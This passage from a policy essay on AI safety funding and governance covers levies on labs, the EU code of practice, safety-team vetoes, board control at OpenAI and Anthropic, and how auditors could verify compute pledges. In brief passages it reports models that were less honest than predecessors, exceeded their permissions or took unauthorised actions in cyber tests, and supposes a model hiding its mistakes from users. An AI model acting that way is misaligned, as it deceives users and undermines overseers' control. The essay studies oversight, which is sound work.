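The project also shows how quickly public programmes can stop. In February, the government said a second round was due to open. The institute now says on its page that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

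Publicly funded computers are no safer from politics. In August 2024, a newly elected British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had promised, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ten months later, it revived the Edinburgh project and committed up to £750 million to it. A researcher who had planned a three-year project around that computer would have lost nearly a year.

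One advantage of public funding over any arrangement that relies on the labs is that a researcher can publish a result that embarrasses OpenAI without depending on OpenAI to renew their funding, as long as OpenAI isn't also a funder.

### A levy on developers

A levy would make the labs pay for research they don't control. Even a low rate would now raise a lot. Take 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026:

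1% × $16.3 billion = $163 million in six months

The UK AI Security Institute advertised funding of about £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year in 2025. If its budget is still about that size, it gets $44 million every six months, and a 1 per cent levy on one company's revenue would raise nearly four times as much in that time. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, so the levy would raise about $100 million in three months, more than the institute's annual budget.

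Anthropic's $163 million would be only 1.8 per cent of what it spent on computing and infrastructure in those six months. A levy at this rate could pay for many researchers and evaluators, but not for as much computing power as a frontier lab has. Researchers could rent computers with the money, but they would still need the lab's permission to study an unreleased model.

Legislators would have to choose what to tax. A levy on profits would have raised nothing from OpenAI, which had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in that quarter. A levy on revenue would miss labs that have no product to sell. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that investors have put $23 billion into 29 new research labs. Fewer than 35 per cent of them had released a commercial product. One of the labs, Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, has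 raised $8 billion and plans no product before superintelligence. A levy on computing power would reach these labs and would grow with the activity that creates the danger. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the idea of funding safety research with a tax on GPUs.

Income from a revenue levy would also have been erratic. In the first half of 2025, the levy would have raised less than $12 million from Anthropic, a fourteenth of what it would have raised a year later. An agency can't hire well when its income varies that much, so it would need to save in good years to cover bad ones.

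#### The precedent of drug-review fees

The United States has charged the drug industry for its own regulation since 1992. Before then, the FDA had too few reviewers and often took about two years to decide on a new drug, which angered companies and patients, especially people with AIDS. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines.

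Congress protected the money in two ways. The FDA could spend it only on reviewing drugs, and could collect the fees only if Congress kept its own funding for the agency above a floor that rose with inflation. This stopped legislators from using the fees to replace the agency's ordinary budget. The FDA hired hundreds of reviewers, and typical review times fell to about a year by the end of the decade. The fee for a new drug that needs clinical data is now more than $4 million, and fees cover about two-thirds of the cost of reviewing drugs for people.

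The restriction that protected the money also distorted the agency's work. At first, the FDA couldn't use the fees to watch for harm from drugs already on sale. Congress allowed some of this in 2002 and much more in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Keeping drug review above its spending floor also left less money for the FDA's other duties.

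The deadlines may also have done harm. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data.

Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the current law expires in September 2027. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates its goals with the companies that pay the fees. If the talks failed, the agency would lose most of its reviewers, so it is in a weak position to ask for anything the industry strongly opposes.

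Any AI levy should copy the drug-fee rule that public funding can't fall below a set level. Otherwise, a government could replace the money it already spends on safety research with the labs' money and leave the total unchanged. The levy should not copy the narrow limits on how drug fees could be spent. If legislators let an agency spend the levy only on testing finished models, research on controlling later ones would get none of it, just as safety monitoring of drugs already on sale got no fee money in the 1990s.

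### A legal duty to spend enough

The European Union has come closest to making labs fund their safety work by law. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers from those models. A code of practice describes one way to comply. Measure 8.2 of the code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of resources "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models" to the people responsible for managing those risks. The resources must include staff, money, access to information and "computational resources".

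Naming compute is an advance, because a lab can't meet the measure by hiring people and leaving them without chips. But the measure sets no minimum. The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk, and a lab and a regulator could disagree by a factor of ten about how much that requires.

The duty also applies to the risks of the company's own models and to the people who manage those risks. It clearly covers a team testing the next release, but it might not cover a group working on how to control systems several generations away. The code's introduction does, however, encourage companies to advance the science of AI safety.

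OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all signed the code, according to the European Commission. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the resource clause. Meta refused to sign any of it but still has to comply with the act itself (Euronews, 2025). Signing is voluntary, and a company may show in another way that it meets its legal obligations.

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and recall them since 2 August 2026. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with $30 billion in revenue could be fined up to $900 million. Because the maximum fine grows with the company, it helps with the problem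 that growth makes promises harder to keep.

The threat's credibility depends on the office's own budget. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the act to 200. They warned that the office would lose the best candidates to Britain's institute unless it paid more and hired faster. A small office could easily confirm that a company had a safety budget, but would find it much harder to prove that the budget was too small.

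### Moving resources when a threshold is crossed

A funding rule can also be designed to take effect only when the danger grows. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and their colleagues start from the premise that AI may soon do most AI research. They want the government to decide in advance how much automation of that research would pose severe risks. If labs pass that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. Those resources could go to making further automation safer or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

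They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they recommend only preparing for it now. They want any measure to have few downsides if the danger never appears, to avoid penalising the more careful labs and countries, and to be hard for a government or a few companies to abuse. Bengio and colleagues also favoured rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches capability milestones and relax if progress slows.

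The timing is the best part of the idea. Automated research would raise the return on capability work, which is when a lab has the most reason to cut its safety budget. But an incentive big enough to prevent this might be very expensive. In the invented example at the start, breaking a promise gained the lab $800 million and cost it $600 million, so a payment of just over $200 million would make it keep the promise. If each dollar of capability work earned $3 instead of $1.80, the payment would have to exceed $1.4 billion. At some point a penalty or a legal limit is cheaper for the public than a subsidy.

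The proposal also may not help safety research, because a company could respond to the incentive by moving chips from its riskiest experiments to its paying customers. That would usefully slow the dangerous work, but it would not fund any alignment experiments.

Someone also has to declare that labs have crossed the threshold. The labs know best how much of their research is done by AI, but the declaration would restrict them, so they have a reason not to make it, as Anthropic found with its own thresholds.

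### The case against fixed shares

The simplest way to meet a spending target is to rename existing spending. Suppose a law requires a lab with a $9 billion research budget to spend a third of it on safety. The lab already spends $300 million on alignment research and $500 million on testing for dangerous capabilities. Its accountants then reclassify as safety $700 million of computer security, $600 million of monitoring and $900 million of training that teaches models to follow instructions. That brings the total to $3 billion, so the lab meets the requirement without hiring anyone or moving any chips to safety work.

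Companies do relabel other expenses as research when they gain from it. China gives a lower tax rate to firms whose research spending exceeds a set share of their sales. Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, estimated that about 24 per cent of the research spending that firms reported was relabelled in this way. That is a lot of cheating, but most of the reported spending was real. The problem could be worse at an AI lab, because safety work is harder to separate from product development than research is from administrative salaries. Training a model to remember its instructions, for example, is both safety work and product development.

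A large target can also waste money. If the lab in the example honestly raised its alignment budget from $300 million to $3 billion in a year, it would need ten times as much good work to fund. There aren't ten times as many good alignment researchers to hire. It could buy more chips and AI agents, but people would still have to check the agents' work. The lab might also take researchers from universities and public institutes, which would weaken the institutions best placed to check its work.

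The research may also fail. Bengio and colleagues, who proposed the one-third spending target, wrote that they didn't know whether technical work could solve the problems in time. A lab that had met the target every year could use that record to argue for releasing a model that nobody knew how to control.

These objections count heavily against using a large, loosely defined share to measure safety, but less against using a small one to stop a team's budget from collapsing. If a rule reserved 5 per cent of a lab's research compute for a named alignment group, for example, managers would have little room to relabel other work as alignment research, because the group's members would know at once if they hadn't received the compute. The rule wouldn't show whether 5 per cent was enough, and a regulator would still have to judge the lab by whether its models were safe.

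## How a safety team could be given the power to delay or stop a model

A safety team with a guaranteed budget may still have no say over which models its company trains and releases. Suppose the head of safety finds on Monday that a new model sometimes hides its mistakes from users, but the head of research thinks the flaw is minor and wants to release the model on Friday. Whether the release goes ahead depends on how the company makes such decisions.

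In the simplest arrangement, both sides put their case to the chief executive, who decides. This can work. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, safety staff at Anthropic warned Dario Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was about to launch, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he told the staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that Amodei had given up more in 2022, when he held back the first version of Claude about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. But in 2025 the staff could only warn him, and another chief executive might have launched on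 time.

If the company can't release a model without the head of safety's approval, the head of research has to fix any flaw that the head of safety objects to or persuade them to approve the model anyway. The weakness is that the chief executive usually appoints the head of safety. If the head of safety refuses, the chief executive can appoint someone more agreeable and still release the model within days.

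A veto that only the board can overturn prevents this, provided the board also controls the head of safety's appointment, pay and dismissal. The chief executive would have to ask the directors to overrule the veto. Many disputes would probably never reach the board, because few chief executives would want to justify to it the release of a model that their head of safety considers dangerous.

A board safety committee gives directors the power to stop the model. They can use it only if they hear about the flaw before Friday, so the head of safety needs the right to call them without asking the chief executive first.

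Internal auditors would check only after Friday whether the company had followed its own procedure, and would report to the board without going through management. The audit might deter an executive from skipping the next review, but it wouldn't undo the release.

### Who can dismiss whom at OpenAI

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman when the company created it in May 2024. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee's members were then all directors who didn't work for the company.

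The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, could have challenged the change, so OpenAI gave them undertakings. Delaware's statement of no objection sets out several:

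- The committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may observe its meetings.
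- OpenAI must warn the attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The Foundation's board appoints and removes the company's directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. The chief executive's managers hire and fire the safety staff. At the time of the restructuring, however, Altman and almost all the other Foundation directors sat on both boards, so if the committee had complained to the Foundation about the company, the complaint would have gone mostly to the company's own directors. The undertakings required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year.

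Below the board, OpenAI's safety staff only advise. Under the April 2025 version of its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive, or someone he names, decides, though the board can reverse the decision. So the head of safety in the example would probably lose to a determined chief executive unless Kolter's committee heard about the dispute in time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

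OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023 and had to take him back, which shows how hard it is for a board to dismiss a chief executive. Halting one release is a smaller step, and directors may be more willing to take it.

### Anthropic's Trust and its new shareholders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives a small group of outsiders power over the company's directors rather than its models. The trustees own no shares in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, they choose their own successors and can elect and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* presented it as remarkable that the founders were "ceding control of their corporate board".

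The board can dismiss Amodei, but this would be a slow remedy for the head of safety in the example. The trustees would have to replace directors, and the new directors would have to confront or replace him. By then the model would have been public for weeks. The Trust's newer power to request an outside review of a risk report is quicker, but a critical review doesn't stop a release.

Anthropic has a senior executive responsible for its safety policy. In October 2024, it gave this job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. A co-founder is hard to ignore, but Kaplan was also one of the people responsible for building the models.

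Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The company's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 made it harder to predict who those shareholders will be. It also showed shareholders how much they can gain or lose. Scripps News reports that Anthropic was worth $2 trillion at one point on its first day of trading and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month.

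The listing helped outsiders in one way, because a company that makes a false statement in its prospectus takes a legal risk. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of Anthropic, points out that the prospectus disclosed the delay to the next model before Amodei announced it on 30 November, so its author believes the delay was real. He also notes that index funds had to buy Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement, because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes. The rise in the share price that day is therefore poor evidence that investors liked the delay.

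### What the labs have put in writing

Few labs have written down who can overrule whom. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks and found a median overall score of 18 per cent. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median score for governance, which covers who decides, who can challenge the decision and how the board oversees it, was 20 per cent.

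The companies scored especially low on independent checks. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having a senior executive in charge of risk. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Emirati company, scored 25 per cent each for mentioning a similar role, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The researchers recorded their reasons and any supporting quotations for each score. They measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company with a weak arrangement could still score highly. But the low scores are hard to excuse, because a company that copied the best governance practice of each of its peers would score 75 per cent. That would be a bigger improvement on the median than in any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can borrow governance methods from other industries, while some of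 the science needed to measure AI risks doesn't exist yet.

Writing down a safety team's powers could also give them some legal force. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. A lab that put a safety veto in its framework might have to pay if it ignored the veto. The fine would be small for a large lab, since Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The publicity could still hurt. But the same law gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the veto out of the framework.

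### How internal audit would work

Gomez and colleagues propose that a chief audit executive plan what to examine, subject to the board's approval. The auditors could work at three levels, which differ in cost and in how long the findings stay useful.

| What auditors examine | Example of a question | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what it can really do? | Quickly | High | High |
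| The systems around it | Does monitoring catch misuse, and are the model weights secure? | Less quickly | Medium | Medium |
| The company's decisions | Did anyone bypass a release check or override an objection? | Slowly | Low | Low |

The simplest kind of audit is the most useful for verifying a safety team's authority. An auditor could list every model released in the past year, check whether the head of safety had approved each one, and ask the board about the exceptions. This takes persistence and access to documents, but little knowledge of machine learning.

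An annual audit would often be too late, because major releases come roughly every 110 days. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest examining some things more often than others. They favour an audit chief who is employed by the company and brings in outside specialists. The specialists would add skill and credibility, while the company could still limit who sees its most sensitive material. Auditors might read that material in a secure room where they couldn't copy it, or have access to it for a limited time.

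The auditors would be only as independent as the board they report to. Gomez and colleagues cite Schuett's concern about preserving independence in fast-moving companies led by their founders. If the directors usually side with the founder, an auditor can report every ignored objection to them without changing anything.

### Who made the decisions of 2026

The best evidence that a safety team has authority would be a case where it stopped a model the chief executive wanted to release. None of the main decisions of 2026 is clearly such a case.

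| Decision | What came before it | Evidence behind it | Who explained it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | The break-in at Hugging Face | The incident, and early tests of Astra's hacking skills | Altman | A chief executive's choice, with pressure from a company threshold |
| OpenAI drops GPT‑6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal tests | The model was less honest than its predecessor and exceeded its permissions | Saachi Jain, interim head of safety systems | The safety staff's influence, but not a power to overrule Altman |
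| Anthropic delays its next model, autumn | No incident, according to Amodei | The company's view that its security and alignment needed work | Amodei | A chief executive's choice |

Besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI's August announcement described a halt to research workloads in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet. The company stopped these workloads after the Hugging Face incident and then restarted them one at a time, Help Net Security reports. A significant number had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, and OpenAI gave safety research high priority. The company said it had "incurred great cost", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

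On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The staff who tested Astra therefore didn't have to rely on persuasion alone, because their results triggered a procedure that OpenAI had already published. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

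But OpenAI's leaders kept the final decision. OpenAI promises that when it finds an unacceptable risk it will respond "appropriately including by slowing or stopping", which lets the company decide both what is unacceptable and what is appropriate. Altman explained the pause by saying the company had always promised to act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety. The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team that tests for catastrophic risks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) relays the company's denial and its explanation that research leaders for each type of risk reported to Jain. Because the team's existence was in dispute that week, it would be strange to credit the pause to its authority.

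The shelving of GPT‑6.1 Astra is better evidence of the safety staff's influence, since the reasons came from their tests and Jain explained the decision. But Altman agreed with it, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if he had disagreed.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic first responded to OpenAI's August pause by saying that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. The article also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the two companies' models in cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's confidence.

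Anthropic had decided on a delay of its own by 26 October, when it filed its prospectus. It told investors the delay was needed to protect its model weights from theft. METR didn't publish its finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress until November, so the published report can't have prompted the decision. However, METR had begun its work at the company in October and may have shared early results.

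Amodei decided the extent of the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued while Anthropic reviewed its training data and moved its most sensitive work to tightly restricted computers. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, although it had updated two of its top models on 9 November. Amodei said the pause had been costly. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

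### Rules that take effect on their own

A rule agreed in advance can stop a model without anyone having to confront the chief executive. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts during training is close to this. It favours pausing when staff are in doubt, so they don't have to prove first that the model is dangerous. It helps stop a training run that has gone wrong, but it doesn't settle whether to release a model that has behaved well so far.

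Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives details of the common limits that OpenAI wants labs to observe until they can monitor their models better. He would set the limits partly by log-perplexity, which researchers calculate from a model's predictions. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens,

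log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*

A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI measured its models on some of its own code that they hadn't seen in training. The table uses the figures in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts them into the probability a model typically gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

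| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could usefully reason in steps |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Models became far better at cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model began to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | OpenAI expects major new abilities but doesn't know which |

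Labs measure prediction error throughout pretraining, so with a limit of this kind they could stop a run before they had a finished model. A numerical limit also leaves less room for argument than a word such as "severe".

However, log-perplexity doesn't capture progress from later stages of training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from those later stages, so a limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed every improvement of those three years. Labs also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Pachocki acknowledges several of these problems and wants to use other measurements too.

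Restarting is harder to automate than stopping. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't settle how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. A lab might stop automatically at the limit, but someone would have to decide whether its new monitor was good enough while billions of dollars' worth of chips sat idle.

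Anthropic's 14-day wait, which begins when training ends, avoids that problem because anyone can tell when two weeks have passed. Mynavi News explains that one purpose is to give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps to build the next. Before the wait begins, Anthropic has to make difficult judgements about whether a model advances the frontier and so must wait, when its training has ended, and whether a project counts as exempt safety work.

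The Tech Trenches post reports that its author's coding agents have ignored written instructions, and argues that a company rule is just as easy to ignore unless software enforces it. Anthropic could make its systems reject capability researchers' requests to a new model until the fifteenth day. Anyone breaking the rule would then have to change the permissions, which would leave a record for an auditor. Amodei could still end the experiment at any time.

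### Evidence from banks and aircraft

Banks provide the best statistical evidence that the standing of risk managers matters. In a 2013 Journal of Finance study of large American bank holding companies, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and had high pay relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience.

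Banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis, as measured by the index, had fewer bad loans and did better during it. Between 1995 and 2010, banks that scored higher in one year also had lower tail risk the next, meaning their shares lost less on the worst 5 per cent of trading days.

The study can't fully separate cause from effect, because a cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for lasting differences between banks, but a bank can become more cautious over time. Banks also had decades of data on bad loans, while nobody has data on superintelligence. Still, the finding suggests an easy way to judge a lab's safety team, by checking whether its head is one of the company's senior executives and how much that person earns.

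Boeing shows what can happen when employees have formal authority but remain under their managers' control. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let some of a manufacturer's engineers certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. These engineers once answered directly to the FAA, but under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers.

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a committee of the House of Representatives examined the system that lets Boeing employees certify planes on the regulator's behalf. Its 2020 report cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of the certifying employees who responded said they felt undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't prove that pressure caused the crashes, but it does show that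 many employees felt pressured even with the regulator's authority behind them, which no lab's safety team has.

Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve each of these employees and forbidding supervisors to interfere with their work. Boeing also reorganised how they were managed. In 2024, an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that the reorganisation had helped, but that Boeing could still retaliate through pay and the order in which it laid people off. A lab that wanted to protect its safety staff would have to prevent these forms of retaliation as well as dismissal.

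### Whether a veto would backfire

A veto could make a lab less safe if people hid information from whoever held it. A researcher who expects a strange result to stop the project for a month may decide not to mention it. Anthropic's old thresholds gave the company a similar incentive. Staff can also hide bad news from a safety team that has no veto, however. The best protection is to give the team direct access to training logs and monitoring alerts, so it doesn't have to wait for someone to report them.

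A veto could also lead to bad judgement. The person who holds it may take most of the blame for a disaster but little for a needless delay, and so refuse nearly everything. Let *a* be what it would cost that person to approve a dangerous model, and *b* the cost of blocking a safe one. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, someone who cares only about those costs will block it when

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

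A reviewer with a veto can be too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on how the company treats them. If approving a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad for the reviewer as blocking a safe one, the reviewer blocks any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the two mistakes would be equally bad for the reviewer, perhaps because blocking a release means losing a bonus and annoying colleagues, the reviewer blocks only models with more than a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous.

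The harms to the public from a wrong decision are different again. If a flaw would at worst do four times as much harm as a delay, the sensible cut-off for blocking a model is a 20 per cent chance of that harm, and a reviewer who blocks at 1 per cent is far too strict. If a disaster would do 9,999 times as much harm as a delay, the cut-off is 0.01 per cent, and the same reviewer is too lenient. This is a good reason to confine the veto to severe and irreversible dangers and leave ordinary product flaws to managers.

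Some people also worry that engineers will stop thinking about safety once another team has the final say. A lab can reduce that risk by having the people who build a model write the safety case and the safety team challenge it.

A time limit would make the power easier to use and harder to abuse. The head of safety could stop a release or a training run for two weeks without anyone's permission, and for longer by giving written reasons to a board committee. The chief executive could appeal to the committee, which would have to record why it agreed or refused. Internal auditors would check every case where the company went ahead despite an objection. Only the board could dismiss the head of safety or cut their pay. OpenAI could build this on its existing committee, while Anthropic would need to give its directors or trustees power over individual models as well as people.

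## How outsiders could check that promised resources arrive

Nobody can check a lab's promise of safety compute until the lab explains what it counts as safety. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute used by the work it covers. A lab that monitored all its ordinary work this way could therefore count about a sixth of its total compute as safety without running any alignment experiments.

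If the lab monitors only a fraction *f* of that work, monitoring's share of all its compute is

0.2*f* / (1 + 0.2*f*)

That comes to 9.1 per cent if the lab monitors half of its work and 2 per cent if it monitors a tenth. Without knowing *f*, nobody can convert OpenAI's 20 per cent into a share of the company's compute.

### Separate categories and a stated total

A lab could avoid most of this confusion by reporting each kind of work separately. The table shows how a hypothetical lab might report 1,000 units of compute for one quarter.

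| Use | Units |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 400 |
| Making models more capable | 420 |
| Monitoring models in use | 100 |
| Training the next release to behave well | 30 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 20 |
| Security | 20 |
| Research on controlling future systems | 10 |

The last five rows add up to 180 units. If the lab leaves customers out of the total, it can truthfully announce that 30 per cent of its compute goes to safety. A critic who counts only the last row and divides by the full total, customers included, can truthfully put the figure at 1 per cent. Readers with the table could work out both numbers and decide which one answers their question.

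Some jobs, such as training a model to remember its instructions, belong in two rows. Listing them in a "mixed" row would be more accurate than inventing a split. Compute used by AI agents should go in the row for the work they do, because agents now do a growing share of the research.

The lab should also list chip-hours by type of chip, because an hour on Nvidia's A100 provides at most about a third of the calculations of an hour on its successor, the H100.

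Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing labs is premature, because labs don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She is right about risk, but compute is easier to check, because there is normally a record of whether a chip ran the alignment group's job. Once a lab has defined its terms, a budget pledge is one of the few safety promises that an auditor could check with existing methods.

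### An audit of a compute pledge

Suppose a lab has promised a named alignment group 5 per cent of its research compute every quarter. The auditor first converts the promise into a number. If the lab's research used 200 million chip-hours that quarter, it owed the group 10 million. If the promise doesn't define "research compute" or set a schedule, the auditor should report that nobody can check it and stop there, as an auditor of OpenAI's 2023 pledge would have had to do.

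The next step is to get the records of the lab's clusters, which are large groups of connected chips. A program called a scheduler assigns each job to particular chips and logs who submitted the job, for which project, how many chips it used, and when it started and finished.

The log may be incomplete, so the auditor compares it with records from outside the research department, such as cloud providers' bills. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the log accounts for only 200 million, the auditor asks about the other 16 million. Idle time and repairs may explain most of them, but if all 16 million went to unlogged research, the lab owed the alignment group another 800,000 chip-hours.

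The auditor adds up the jobs labelled "alignment" to get the amount the lab claims to have delivered, then finds out who chose those labels and whether anyone changed them later. If a manager relabelled a thousand jobs in the last week of the quarter, the auditor should ask why, though there may be an innocent reason.

The auditor then tests the labels by drawing a random sample from a frozen copy of the log. For each job in the sample, someone who understands machine learning reads the code, the settings and the results, and judges whether the job was alignment research. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, each job drawn has a 95 per cent chance of being correctly labelled. The chance that a sample of 60 contains at least one wrong label is

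1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

| Share of jobs with the wrong label | Chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |

If all 60 labels are right, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of the labels in the log are wrong. That is accurate enough to check whether a lab delivered roughly what it promised, and a few people could do the audit in a few weeks.

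The log contains only jobs that ran, so the auditor also interviews researchers in private and reads their written requests. These show which requests managers refused, how long the others waited, and whether the lab interrupted them for more urgent work. The shortage at OpenAI became public because people who knew about the refusals talked to a reporter.

Staff will talk freely to an auditor only if they know they are allowed to. According to thezvi, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's stated complaint was about how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, a sensible employee would now want a written rule about what they may tell an auditor.

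Finally, the auditor publishes how much compute the lab promised, how much it delivered, how many labels in the sample were wrong, and what the lab withheld. The report should also list what the alignment group produced with its compute, because 10 million chip-hours can yield excellent research or very little. Other experts can then judge the work, which a budget auditor isn't qualified to do.

### What a sample can miss

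A random sample of jobs can miss a mislabelled job that uses much of the compute. Suppose a log lists 10,000 alignment jobs, of which 9,999 use about 100 chip-hours each and one uses a million. If the largest job is really capability research, only about half of the logged compute went to alignment. A random sample of 60 jobs has only a 0.6 per cent chance of including that job.

Financial auditors deal with this by sampling dollars rather than invoices, which makes large invoices more likely to be selected. An auditor of compute could sample chip-hours in the same way. Each chip-hour drawn would have about a 50 per cent chance of belonging to the big job, so a sample of 60 would almost certainly include it.

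The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises a wrong label. If reviewers spot only half of the wrong labels, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 60 falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Reviewers are most likely to miss deliberate mislabelling, since a lab that wanted to cheat would relabel work that looks like safety research. Even honest reviewers will disagree about whether training a model to follow instructions counts as safety research. A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first one's answers would show how often they disagree.

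Sampling can't show whether the compute arrived when the group needed it. A lab could deliver nothing for the first ten weeks of a quarter, then provide all the promised compute in the last three, and still meet the quarterly total. Weekly totals from the same log would reveal the delay and take almost no extra work to produce.

### Evaluators with desks inside the labs

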